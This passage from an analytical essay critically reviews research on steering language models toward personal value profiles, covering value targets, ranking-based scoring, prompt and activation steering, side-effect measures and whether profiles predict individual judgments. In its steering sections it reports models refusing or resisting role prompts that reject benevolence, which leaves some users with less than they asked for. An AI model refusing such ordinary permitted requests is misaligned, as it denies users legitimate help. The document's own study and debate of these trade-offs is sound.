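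Ye and colleagues removed the cut-off and report that the results improved. They also changed the evaluator, the target and the point at which training stopped, and they don't report the effect of removing the cut-off separately. With all these changes, the model's harmlessness score rose from -1.52 to -1.40 (higher is better) and its helpfulness score fell from 2.15 to 2.13. When they used their own five factors instead of Schwartz's ten values, harmlessness was -1.26 and helpfulness was 2.16. Without margins of error, it is hard to know how much of these differences is noise.

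### Targets taken from people's preferences

Someone still has to choose the target. Yao and colleagues suggest three sources: experts, survey averages for a country, and an individual's own questionnaire. Ye and colleagues add a fourth, which they call distillation. They take pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, score both with the evaluator, and look for the target that is close to the winners and far from the losers. For each value, they choose the $x$ that minimizes

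$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( |x - s_{\text{win}}| - |x - s_{\text{lose}}| \right).$$

The result stopped changing after about 16,000 pairs.

| Value | Hand-set target | Distilled target |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 0 | -0.1 |
| Hedonism | 0 | 1 |
| Achievement | 1 | 0 |
| Power | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 1 |
| Conformity | 1 | 1 |
| Tradition | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 |
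| Universalism | 1 | 1 |

Ye and colleagues say that the distilled target closely matches the hand-set one and that this shows their method works. The targets agree to within 0.1 on eight of the ten values, but on the other two they are at opposite ends of the scale from 0 to 1. This difference matters for how an assistant behaves, because the first target rewards replies that get things done and the second rewards replies that favour pleasure. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because each target sets five values at 1 and leaves the rest near 0. Someone who picked five of the ten values at random would match at least four of the hand-set five about 10% of the time.

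Nearly all the distilled numbers are 0, 1 or -1, and the formula helps explain why. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 510 of the winning replies and 490 of the losing replies score 1 on security, and the rest score 0. The sum falls in a straight line from 510 − 490 = 20 at $x = 0$ to 490 − 510 = −20 at $x = 1$. The distilled target is therefore 1, although people's choices barely favoured security. The target would also have been 1 if 900 of the winners and 100 of the losers had scored 1.

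So a distilled target often records which direction people prefer but not how strongly. This is a serious limitation, because developers treat the target as a position on a scale. The targets for Ye and colleagues' own five factors are -1 for risk-taking and 1 for the other four, including self-competence, although they found in a separate analysis that self-competence was associated with less safe replies.

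Distillation also pools many people's choices into one set of numbers, much as RLHF does. Value targets were supposed to solve that problem, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single, consistent target. Marta could at least read the numbers and object to them, but if she and her brother had both supplied preferences, the numbers wouldn't describe either of them.

### What one unit is worth

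The distance in BaseAlign treats a gap of one unit on security as equal to a gap of one unit on benevolence, and nothing in the method justifies this. The scores record whether a reply supports a value, and replies can support some values more easily than others. Almost any warning supports security, while few replies to ordinary questions concern tradition.

Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of scores on that value measures how unusual the gap is, but not how much it matters. Suppose that scores across replies have a standard deviation of 0.8 for security and 0.2 for tradition. A gap of 0.4 is then half a standard deviation on security and two on tradition. Tradition would dominate the distance because it rarely comes up, which is a poor reason to care about it more.

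Even within one value, equal steps on the scale can differ in importance. On security, a reply at -1 undermines someone's safety, a reply at 0 does not, and a reply at 1 actively supports safety. When someone asks about hitmen, the step from -1 to 0 matters far more than the step from 0 to 1, but each reduces the distance by one. Zero is also ambiguous. A target of 0 for hedonism could mean that pleasure should have average importance or that it should not come up. The formula applies the second meaning, so it would penalize an assistant that recommends a good beach while helping to plan a holiday.

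A developer could weight each gap by its importance. Marta might decide that errors on authority are twice as bad as errors on purity. Her questionnaire doesn't provide those weights, because it measures how strongly she holds each concern, not how much she minds when an assistant gets it wrong.

Intermediate targets are also hard to train toward if the evaluator gives only whole-number labels. Suppose the target for security is 0.5. A reply labelled 0 and a reply labelled 1 are both 0.5 away, so a model that always supports security, one that never mentions it and one that supports it half the time would all have the same average distance, and training wouldn't favour any of them. An evaluator with finer grades would avoid this, and VALUEFLOW's intensity scale is an attempt to provide them. Another method, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector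 Activation*, adjusts values inside the model instead of rewarding replies, but a developer who uses it still has to decide how much adjustment corresponds to a given score.

There is the same gap between Marta's questionnaire and her assistant. Yao and colleagues propose using individual questionnaires and national surveys as targets, but their 2023 paper gives no rule for converting the answers into numbers between -1 and 1. Rescaling her 1-to-5 answers linearly would turn Marta's 4.5 for authority into 0.75. But her 4.5 measures how well six statements describe her, while an evaluator's 0.75 would measure how strongly a reply, or an average of many replies, supports authority. A person can hold a value strongly but seldom bring it up. If Marta wrote advice to a friend about an ageing parent, an evaluator might score it at 0.2 for authority, and an assistant trained to a target of 0.75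 would then sound far more deferential than she does.

Developers could measure how questionnaire scores convert to evaluator scores instead of assuming a conversion. They could ask several hundred people to fill in the questionnaire and then write replies to the same requests the model receives. The same evaluator would score both sets of replies, and the typical score for people with an authority score of 4.5 on the questionnaire could serve as the model's target. The evaluator would have to treat human and machine prose alike, and most people write less carefully than a language model, so some of the difference in scores might come from style. Still, people and models would be doing the same task and be scored on the same scale.

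## Moving a model along one value without moving the others

If Marta lowers her authority target from 4.5 to 3.5, then under the fourth premise her assistant should become less deferential while its loyalty, purity and other scores stay the same. Developers have tried to do this by describing the target in a prompt, changing the numbers inside the model while it runs, and training the model. To know whether these methods work, they need to measure how strongly a reply expresses a value, which is difficult.

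### Scoring a reply by ranking it

The simplest method is to have a language model rate a text's support for a value from -10 to +10. Kim and colleagues tried this on 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, and different models gave very different ratings. For 48% of the texts, the ratings differed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. The models' rankings of texts agreed more closely, so Kim and colleagues based VALUEFLOW's scores on rankings.

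| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which models disagreed about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change after rewording the instructions | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is more supportive | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The method starts with a stock of reference texts. For each value, five language models compared pairs of short texts many times and picked the more supportive one. A statistical model then assigns each text a strength $\theta$, so that text A beats text B with probability

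$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}.$$

Two equally strong texts each win half the time, and a text that is one unit stronger wins 73% of the time. The software finds the strengths that best explain all the comparisons and rescales them to run from -10 to +10. On benevolence, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scored +8.5, and one about not helping an old lady up scored -7.5.

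To score a new reply, a judge model ranks it against five reference texts from different parts of the scale. It does this three times with different reference texts, and the reply gets the score that best fits its places in the rankings. A reply that always lands between texts at +3 and +6 will score somewhere between the two.

Ranking is clearly better than rating, but disagreement about the sign of 29% of texts is still a lot. In a check with 25 people, the scores of the reference texts differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, is also one of the models that Kim and colleagues steered, and it scored among the most steerable. They report that other judges gave only modestly different scores, which makes it less likely that the judge's bias towards its own outputs explains this result.

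Kim and colleagues warn that scores for different values are not on a common scale. The comparisons show only how texts on one value differ from each other. The rescaling then sets zero at the average text for that value and uses the most extreme text to set the size of a unit. A +6 for authority and a +6 for care may therefore not be equally strong, and a zero may not be neutral. A developer can use these scores to check whether Marta's assistant has become less deferential, but not whether it gives authority more weight than care.

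### Steering with a prompt

Kim and colleagues steered ten models from late 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They used 32 values, twelve from Schwartz's theory, six from moral foundations theory (with liberty as the sixth), seven from a list of duties and seven from a list of human rights. Each model answered 500 questions and dilemmas, first normally and then with a prompt describing it as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. They coded these four targets as +2, +1, -1 and -2 and measured how far each moved the score from the model's normal answer.

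The models fell into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when prompted to reject a value. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral moved clearly towards values and moderately away from them. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions. The order was the same, but the extremes were smaller, when the prompt gave sample statements by a user instead of a description.

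Safety training explains some of the resistance. Refusals became more common as the targets became more negative, and Claude 4 Sonnet refused much more often than the other models when asked to reject benevolence or universalism. Phi-4 rarely refused but still hardly moved, so two models with similar scores can fail for different reasons.

One published example shows how hard it is to change a single value without changing others. The prompt describes a person who strongly rejects benevolence, which is concern for the well-being of people close to them, and asks whether they would give their savings to charity or spend them on a luxury. Concern for strangers belongs to a different value, universalism, so a person can be cold to their family and still generous to charities. But seven of the ten models made the character generally selfish and chose the luxury. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it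 would not sacrifice its comfort for anyone. Qwen3 gave the money away to spite the character's loved ones, which is arguably the most faithful reading of the prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the part, and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money.

The values also differed in how prompts moved them. Scores for hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt favoured them but hardly fell when it rejected them. Security scores moved mostly down, because they were already high in the models' normal answers. Conformity scores barely moved in either direction.

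The wording of the prompt may partly explain the conformity result. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced conformity in the prompt with its two components, following rules and not upsetting other people. The score was still 4.7 when the prompt rejected conformity directly, but fell to -1.7 when it rejected the two components. If authority behaves the same way, Marta's developer may need to mention parents, bosses and traditions separately.

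A value also seems to affect the models' answers whether or not it is relevant. Steering moved the scores about as much on questions far from the value as on questions close to it. Marta might therefore notice a change in deference in a reply about holiday plans as well as in one about her father.

### Several targets at once

When Kim and colleagues steered pairs of similar values, the effects were roughly additive. Asking for +2 on one value and +1 on the other moved the first further than the second, and swapping the targets reversed this.

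Pairs of opposed values were harder to control. With conformity and hedonism both set to -2, both scores should have fallen, but often one fell sharply while the other hardly changed or rose a little. We would expect this from the Schwartz circle if the models have learned how people usually combine values. It is still a failure of control, because some people care little for either rules or pleasure.

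With five targets, one at +2, two at +1, one at -1 and one at -2, the value at +2 largely determined the outcome. The negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at -2, benevolence ended up near neutral, and conformity could fall even with a target of +1. Marta's six scores would probably have a similar problem. Her authority score is the highest, so a prompt based on her profile might produce a mostly deferential assistant, with her care and proportionality scores having less effect than they should.

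### Finding a foundation inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in these activations that correspond to the five original foundations. They studied seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They tested a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to act as an assistant, for a total of 14 models.

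For each foundation, they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of which GPT-5 mini had written. A further set described breaches of ordinary convention. If $A$ is the set of scenarios for one foundation and $B$ is the comparison set, the direction at a given layer is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j,$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations at the end of scenario $i$. The direction is simply the average for one set minus the average for the other, which Yu and colleagues then scale to a length of one. Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the care scenarios average (3, 1) and the convention scenarios (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and the scaled direction is (1, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 for care, because only the first number counts.

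Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, posts about a foundation scored higher than non-moral posts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, so these models had learned something about each foundation before assistant training.

The directions are less separable than the paper claims when it calls them "highly separable". Even in Qwen2.5 7B, the base model with the clearest separation, a random post about a foundation outscored a random non-moral post only 66% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For loyalty, the typical figure across base models was 56%. Each separation was also measured at the layer where it was largest.

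### Pushing along the direction

To steer a model, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the foundation and a negative one should weaken it. The researchers tried seven strengths, up to 20% of the typical activation size in either direction, and had each model answer the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with $\alpha$.

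This is good evidence that the directions causally influence the answers. However, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that gave a nearly straight, rising line. "68 of 70" therefore means that at least one suitable layer existed in 68 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers to choose from.

The effects were also small. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the slope for authority was 1.42, so the strongest push, 20%, changed the score by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Authority was the least responsive foundation in this model, with a slope less than a fifth of that for care. Lowering Marta's authority score by a full point would take a push of about 70%, if the effect stayed linear that far. A push of 40% was already enough to lower the general-knowledge exam scores of two of the 11 models tested by around five percentage points.

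Yu and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more specific features. When they pushed along the ten features closest to each foundation's direction, the answers moved more than before in 17 of 20 cases. But a direction can fit its label loosely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features assigned to authority include one for polite, expert-style explanations and one for mentions of assistants and their job titles. Strengthening these might make the model sound more authoritative without making it more respectful of parents or tradition.

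### Whether the directions support moral pluralism

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support moral pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions, over accounts that reduce it to harm. This doesn't follow, because they built the directions from five categories they had chosen in advance. Sentences about football, cooking, tax, gardening and trains would also give five directions, and posts on those subjects would separate along them, but this wouldn't show that cooking is a basic dimension of thought. Sentences about different moral foundations also differ in subject matter. The convention scenarios don't control for this, because they match those sentences in length and format but not in subject.

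For the same reason, supporters of the harm-based account can accept that the directions are separate. To use Schein and Gray's comparison with genres of music, a model that can tell jazz from folk may still have learned that both are music. A better test would check whether neutral sentences about bosses and teachers also activate the authority direction. Another would cluster the activations without using the labels and check whether five clusters appear.

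Even with labels, no direction would separate two foundations that a model treated alike, and this nearly happened with loyalty and authority. The separation between them was at most 0.27 in all 14 models, and in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between authority and purity. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance, and they caution against reading the pattern as a direct test of moral foundations theory. That caution is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, where they claim support for pluralism.

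### Why activation steering looks weak in one study and effective in another

Kim and colleagues also tried steering Qwen3 32B through its activations, using directions for the Schwartz values, but found that this gave only limited control. Yu and colleagues found that activation steering worked in nearly every model they tested. The results most likely differ because Kim and colleagues scored open-ended replies, while Yu and colleagues scored questionnaire answers.

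Yu and colleagues scored each answer as the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If a model gives a statement a 3 with probability 0.3, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.2, its score is 3.9. If steering then shifts 0.1 of the probability from 3 to 5, the score rises to 4.1, but the most likely answer is still 4, so a user who saw only that answer would not notice the change. A similarly small change in probabilities may not alter a written reply of up to 100 words enough to move it past any of the reference texts in VALUEFLOW.

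The studies also judge effects of similar size differently. A change of 0.3 points is 7% of the distance from 1 to 5, which would be 1.4 points on VALUEFLOW's 20-point scale. Kim and colleagues might well describe that as limited. The studies used different values and mostly different models too, so the type of output may not explain the whole disagreement. But users receive written replies, so VALUEFLOW's result is the better guide to what activation steering would do for Marta.

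### What moves along with the target

Yu and colleagues report MFQ-2 changes only for the foundation they were steering, so their results don't show whether a push on authority also changed loyalty. The small separation between the two makes this likely. Foundations are often correlated in people too, but a person can still respect authority and dislike group loyalty. A model that hardly distinguishes the two may be unable to represent such a person.

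They did look for effects beyond the MFQ-2, using a direction from authority towards care. According to the theory, pushing a model along this direction should raise the Schwartz values of universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make answers about politics more liberal. The Schwartz scores moved as predicted in 76% of cases, but that percentage counts some evidence twice, because two of its six measures are broader scores that include the other four. Political answers became more liberal in only four of the 14 models, stayed the same in four, and became more conservative in six.

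Yu and colleagues treat the predicted changes as signs that they have found a real moral concept, but for a developer the same changes are side effects. If Marta wants a model to put more weight on care and less on authority, she hasn't necessarily asked for its political views to change.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, set out to measure side effects directly. They prompted language models to generate social scenarios set in 12 countries, each with actions that express or suppress a particular value. Each tested model rated actions before and after steering, and Chen and Shen converted the ratings into scores on the ten Schwartz values. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 4B, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and are mostly small, cheap models. The steering aimed to strengthen security or weaken power, hedonism or stimulation.

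They then checked whether the values moved together. For each pair of values, they calculated the correlation between the two shifts across all the samples, and they combined the correlations into one figure,

$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $R$ is the table of correlations and $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Chen and Shen call this the system-level tax. It counts all joint movement as a cost, even when the joint movement is desirable.

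Their main claim is that interventions with similar success on the target value can have very different taxes. With prompts, movement in the target ranged from 0.18 in the wrong direction for GPT-4o mini to 0.83 in the intended direction for Gemini, on a scale from -1 to 1. But the tax was always between 0.09 and 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02. Differences this small don't support strong conclusions about which interventions are riskier.

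The correlations behind these figures must also be weak. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, and including those ten correlations would make the tax at least 1, so the published figures must exclude them. By the formula, a tax of 0.12 then implies a typical correlation of only 0.04 between the shifts of two values.

However, a low tax doesn't prove that side effects are small. If steering made every answer half a point less benevolent, benevolence would have changed a great deal, but the shift wouldn't correlate with anything because it would be the same in every sample. To find out whether Marta's other scores stay the same, a developer needs the average change in each of them. Chen and Shen define a measure that divides the average change in each value by the change in the target, but their main results rely on the correlations.

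They also compared two kinds of training for weakening the power value in Qwen3 4B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the desired answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. They write that fine-tuning achieved more for a modest tax, but their table shows that DPO achieved more, with a best result of 0.125 compared with 0.029 for fine-tuning. DPO's tax was also usually higher. The final DPO model had a smaller gain and a higher tax than a version saved about two-thirds of the way through training, so more DPO training wasn't always better.

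Shifts in conformity, tradition and security were often the most strongly tied to shifts in other values. Chen and Shen think this reflects the geometry of the Schwartz circle, because the three are neighbours on it. But three of the ten values picked at random would be neighbours about 8% of the time (10 of 120 combinations), so the pattern is suggestive but falls well short of recovering a circle.

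### Harms from reaching the target

Chen and Shen cite *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, by Choi and colleagues (2025), as evidence that training models on value profiles can amplify harmful behaviour. Such harm can occur even when steering is precise, because the target itself may be contempt for other people's welfare. Several models in Kim and colleagues' experiments came close to expressing this contempt accurately when prompted to.

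Resistance to steering is therefore sometimes desirable. Claude 4 Sonnet's refusals make it less steerable, but a developer may want an assistant that can't express every point in the space of values. However, some users will get less than they asked for. Someone who scores low on benevolence may only want advice that puts their own career first, and a model that resists all negative targets can't easily distinguish this request from a dangerous one.

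### Whether the target survives a conversation

Marta's discussion about her father would probably take more than one message. Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B a benevolence target of +2 or -2 at the start of a conversation, then asked each model 100 questions without repeating the target. They ran this 50 times for each model and target. The effect faded towards neutral for both targets, slightly faster for the negative one.

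Unlike that experiment, *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) included a second model, which played a user with its own values and argued for them. The assistants were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, from 2024, and Qwen3 14B, from 2025. Each conversation lasted ten turns and concerned a conflict either between self-direction and security or between universalism and power. The user pushed for the value the assistant was steered toward in some conversations and for the opposite value in others. The experiment used four steering methods and repeated each set-up five times, for a total of 2,850 conversations.

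Liscio and colleagues measured values with a probe, a simple formula that estimates the ten Schwartz values from a model's activations. They trained it on labelled texts, including the Value FULCRA data. At each turn, they subtracted the score for one of the two conflicting values from the score for the other. The probe takes in the whole conversation so far, so the user's words may account for some of the apparent change in the assistant.

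Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the user and the steering favoured opposite values, the assistant usually followed whichever matched its original leaning. Steering Qwen3 14B or Llama 3.1 8B added little to the user's influence when both favoured the same value.

Effects that looked successful early on often faded or reversed. The table shows the change in the probe's score, in standard deviations, between the first and last turns when both the user and the steering favoured power. A positive number means the assistant drifted towards universalism, against both the user and the steering.

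| | System prompt | Prompt with reminders | Activation steering | Adaptive activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | 0.13 | -0.98 | -0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.15 | 0.18 | -0.13 | -0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.56 | -0.44 | -0.12 |

Models steered by a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) drifted most, but not always towards their original leaning. Qwen3 14B leaned towards self-direction but drifted 1.39 towards security under a system prompt, even though the user and the steering both favoured self-direction. Without steering, it drifted 0.87 in the same direction.

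Reminders come from a second model, which checks for drift and adds a firmer instruction when it finds any. How well they worked depended on the assistant. When the steering favoured power and the user favoured universalism, reminders cut Llama 3.1 70B's drift towards universalism from 1.53 to 0.50 but barely changed Qwen3 14B's (1.30 to 1.29). Activation steering reversed less often than prompts, but steering in certain directions made conversations less coherent. Liscio and colleagues had already chosen the weakest steering that had a clear effect, because stronger steering damaged the replies further.

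## How much of a person's judgment a value profile predicts

If steering worked perfectly, Marta's assistant would express her six scores exactly. The fifth premise implies that its advice would then be roughly what she would endorse on reflection. Whether that is true depends on how well the scores predict her judgments.

### Predictive sufficiency

A value profile is predictively sufficient if, once we know it, further facts about the person add little to our predictions of their judgments. Let $Y$ be a person's judgment on question $X$, $V$ their profile and $Z$ any other fact about them. The profile is sufficient if

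$$P(Y \mid X, V, Z) \approx P(Y \mid X, V) \quad \text{for every } Z.$$

For example, an assistant might predict from Marta's six scores a 70% chance that she will want to take her father in. If it then learns that she nursed her mother for three years and regretted it, it might lower the estimate to 30%, which would mean her scores alone were not sufficient for this question.

Even a sufficient profile will lead to some wrong predictions, because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. A profile can also predict fairly well without being sufficient, if a few examples of the person's past judgments would predict better. Testing sufficiency therefore requires comparing predictions from the profile alone with predictions from the profile plus other information.

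Predicting a group's most common answer is also much easier than predicting each member's answer. If 60% of a group favour caring for parents at home, a system that answers "at home" gives the group's most common answer but is wrong about 40% of its members. If every question had two options and a 60–40 split, a system that found the most common answer 59% of the time would agree with a random member only 52% of the time (0.59 × 0.6 + 0.41 × 0.4).

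### Predicting a group's commonest answer

Kim and colleagues, who developed VALUEFLOW, tested whether value profiles help a model predict the opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, and built each group's profile from 5% of the data:

1. They scored how strongly each possible answer supports a value, and averaged the scores according to how many people in the group chose each answer. If 70% chose an answer that scores +6 on universalism and 30% chose one that scores -2, the average is 3.6.
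2. They gave less weight to answers whose content has little to do with the value.
3. They averaged the results over all the questions and rescaled them.

They then put the profile into a prompt and asked the model for the group's most common answer to other questions. For comparison, they used a prompt that gave only the group's label, such as its religion or region.

| | Label only | Value profile | Largest gain (points) | Largest fall (points) |
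|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 59.1% | Income, 4.3 | None |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% | Religion, 12.9 | Region, 3.1 |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 59.1% | Race, 11.5 | Region, 3.8 |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and attribute. With GLM-4, accuracy fell on education, ideology, party and region. The profiles also beat Modular Pluralism, a method that uses separately trained models, but that method scored only 39–48%, well below the simple label.

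The average gains were statistically significant in the paper's tests, but they don't show that values are a good way to summarize a group. Unlike the labels, the profiles contained information from the group's own survey answers, and that extra information may explain the gains. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model the same answers as plain examples. They could also have given it another group's profile to see whether the particular values mattered.

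It is also odd that the largest gains were for race and religion. Value profiles ought to help most where groups differ most in their values, but for party and ideology the changes ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 2.8. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) predicted individual answers to one of the OpinionQA surveys. Knowing a respondent's race raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 52.5%, and knowing their region didn't raise it at all.

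If race predicts people's answers so poorly, the most common answers are probably similar across races, and a model should predict them about as accurately as it does for regions. Yet given only labels, Phi-4 was right 60.3% of the time for regions and 42.8% for races. Plausibly, naming a race led the model to give stereotyped or evasive answers, and the profile gave it more useful information. The improvement is useful, but if this explanation is right, it came from fixing a bad prompt and isn't evidence that the profile captured what was distinctive about the group.

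### Foundation scores and other questionnaires

The moral foundations questionnaires have a longer record of predicting things about individuals. In their third study, Atari and colleagues compared how well the MFQ-1 and MFQ-2 predicted the scores of 1,410 people from three populations on 18 other measures, on topics such as empathy, religiosity, disgust, support for redistribution, authoritarianism and the Schwartz values. Several of these measures have more than one scale, so there were 30 scores to predict.

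On average, the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variance and the MFQ-1 explained 30%. Explaining 37% of the variance means that the average squared error is 37% smaller than if we guessed the population average for everyone. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it shrinks by only about a fifth ($\sqrt{1 - 0.37} \approx 0.79$). This is a good result by the standards of personality research, but it still leaves a wide range of likely scores for any one person.

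Atari and colleagues also added the MFQ-2 scores to predictions that already used all five MFQ-1 scores. These explained a further 13.7% of the variance on average (95% confidence interval 8.2% to 19.3%), so the MFQ-1 scores were far from sufficient, even for predicting other questionnaires. Testing whether the six MFQ-2 scores are sufficient would require adding another measure to them.

Much of this predictive power probably comes from asking people about similar opinions twice. The authority items of the MFQ-2 and parts of the authoritarianism scale both concern obedience and tradition, so the same person's answers to them are likely to correlate. People's habits in using rating scales can inflate that correlation.

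The same person can score differently on two questionnaires for the same foundation. Care scores on the MFQ-1 and MFQ-2 correlated at 0.57, so each accounts for about a third of the variance in the other. The correlations were higher for loyalty and authority (both 0.70) and purity (0.76), but MFQ-2 loyalty scores correlated almost as strongly with MFQ-1 authority (0.67) as with MFQ-1 loyalty. Low reliability in the MFQ-1 may explain some of the mismatch. A developer who switched questionnaires would still change many users' targets, even though their views hadn't changed.

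Concrete opinions are closer to what an assistant needs to predict. Atari and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Koleva and others, in which MFQ-1 scores helped predict people's positions on "culture war" issues even after the researchers allowed for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. Foundation scores thus contain information that those factors lack, but the study doesn't show that the scores are sufficient to predict a person's opinions.

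Critics also object that foundation scores are only weakly related to what people do, such as how much real money they share in economic games. Marta wants her assistant's advice to fit her considered judgment, which she may not always live up to, so this objection matters less for the assistant than for a system that acts on her behalf and tries to do what she would have done.

### Written profiles, demographics and examples

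Sorensen and colleagues tested most directly whether a value profile is enough to predict a person's judgments, using profiles written in sentences. One language model read some of a person's ratings and listed the values or beliefs that might lie behind them. A second model then used the list to predict that person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half, repeating this for five random splits.

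The researchers compared how well written profiles, demographic facts and examples of a person's own ratings predict that person's judgments. The table shows the accuracy of the predictions on the three large datasets with human raters. In the hate speech data, 864 people judged whether comments were offensive, and in the toxicity data, 160 people judged conversations with chatbots.

| What the model knew about the person | OpinionQA | Hate speech | Toxicity |
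|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| All demographic facts | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Written profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Profile and demographics | 62.4% | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| Examples (up to 32, or 16 for toxicity) | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

On OpinionQA, the written profile wasn't sufficient, since adding demographic facts raised accuracy by two points. Most of the useful facts were political, and ideology alone gave 59.2% accuracy, nearly as much as the whole profile. On the other two datasets, demographic facts added essentially nothing to the profile, but examples of the person's own judgments did better than the profile by more than a point, so the profile had lost some of the information in those judgments.

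Accuracy counts only whether the likeliest answer was right, so Sorensen and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. If the model gives that answer a probability $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$, which is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows as $p$ falls. The "usable information" in a profile is the amount by which it reduces the average loss:

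$$I(V) = \text{loss without the profile} - \text{loss with the profile}.$$

On OpinionQA, the loss was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with the profile and 0.829 with 32 examples. The typical probability given to a person's actual answer rose from 37% with no information to 42% with the profile and 44% with the examples. The profile removed about 12% of the initial uncertainty, and the examples removed 16%. Because the examples removed more, some of the uncertainty left after the profile is clearly reducible, although Sorensen and colleagues suggest treating that remainder as irreducible variation among people who share the same values.

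They also calculate that the profiles preserve 74% of the usable information in the examples for OpinionQA, 76% for hate speech and 71% for toxicity. These figures may be too high. The main text describes the profiles and examples as coming from the same ratings, but according to the paper's technical details, the profile writer saw all the ratings set aside for it. For toxicity, that would be about 200 per person on average, compared with at most 16 in the examples condition.

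On the paper's fourth large dataset, ValuePrism, profiles preserved 94% of the information. But each "rater" in ValuePrism is a single value, right or duty, not a person. A profile for a rater that stands for honesty needs little more than the word "honesty", so this result is not evidence of how well a profile can summarize a person like Marta.

On OpinionQA, a written profile carried as much usable information as eight examples, and on the other two datasets it was equivalent to between four and eight. Marta could judge eight cases faster than she could rate the 36 statements of the MFQ-2. Even this comparison again overstates the profile's value, because the model usually needed more than eight ratings to write it.

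The quality of the profile also depends heavily on which model writes it. The figures above are for profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. On toxicity, profiles written by the smaller Gemma 2 27B lowered accuracy to 69.9%, which is below the accuracy with no information about the person. Newer models may well write better profiles than either.

Sorensen and colleagues didn't test numerical scores, so their results don't show how the MFQ-2 would compare with written profiles. Written profiles can include conditions and exceptions that an average score leaves out, and they can be tailored to the task. One profile from the toxicity data mentions a high tolerance for offensive language, which the model inferred from the person's tolerance of it elsewhere. The MFQ-2 has no questions that close to the judgments being predicted. For a fair comparison, the same people would need to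 fill in the MFQ-2, rate a set of dilemmas and then provide enough further ratings for a model to write their profiles.

### Dimensions learned from people's choices

A developer can also let software find the dimensions, using records of which replies people preferred. In a low-rank or factorized reward model, the appeal of reply $y$ to person $i$, who has written prompt $x$, is

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x, y),$$

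where $\phi_k$ scores the reply on learned dimension $k$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that the person gives to that dimension. The scores are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ between people.

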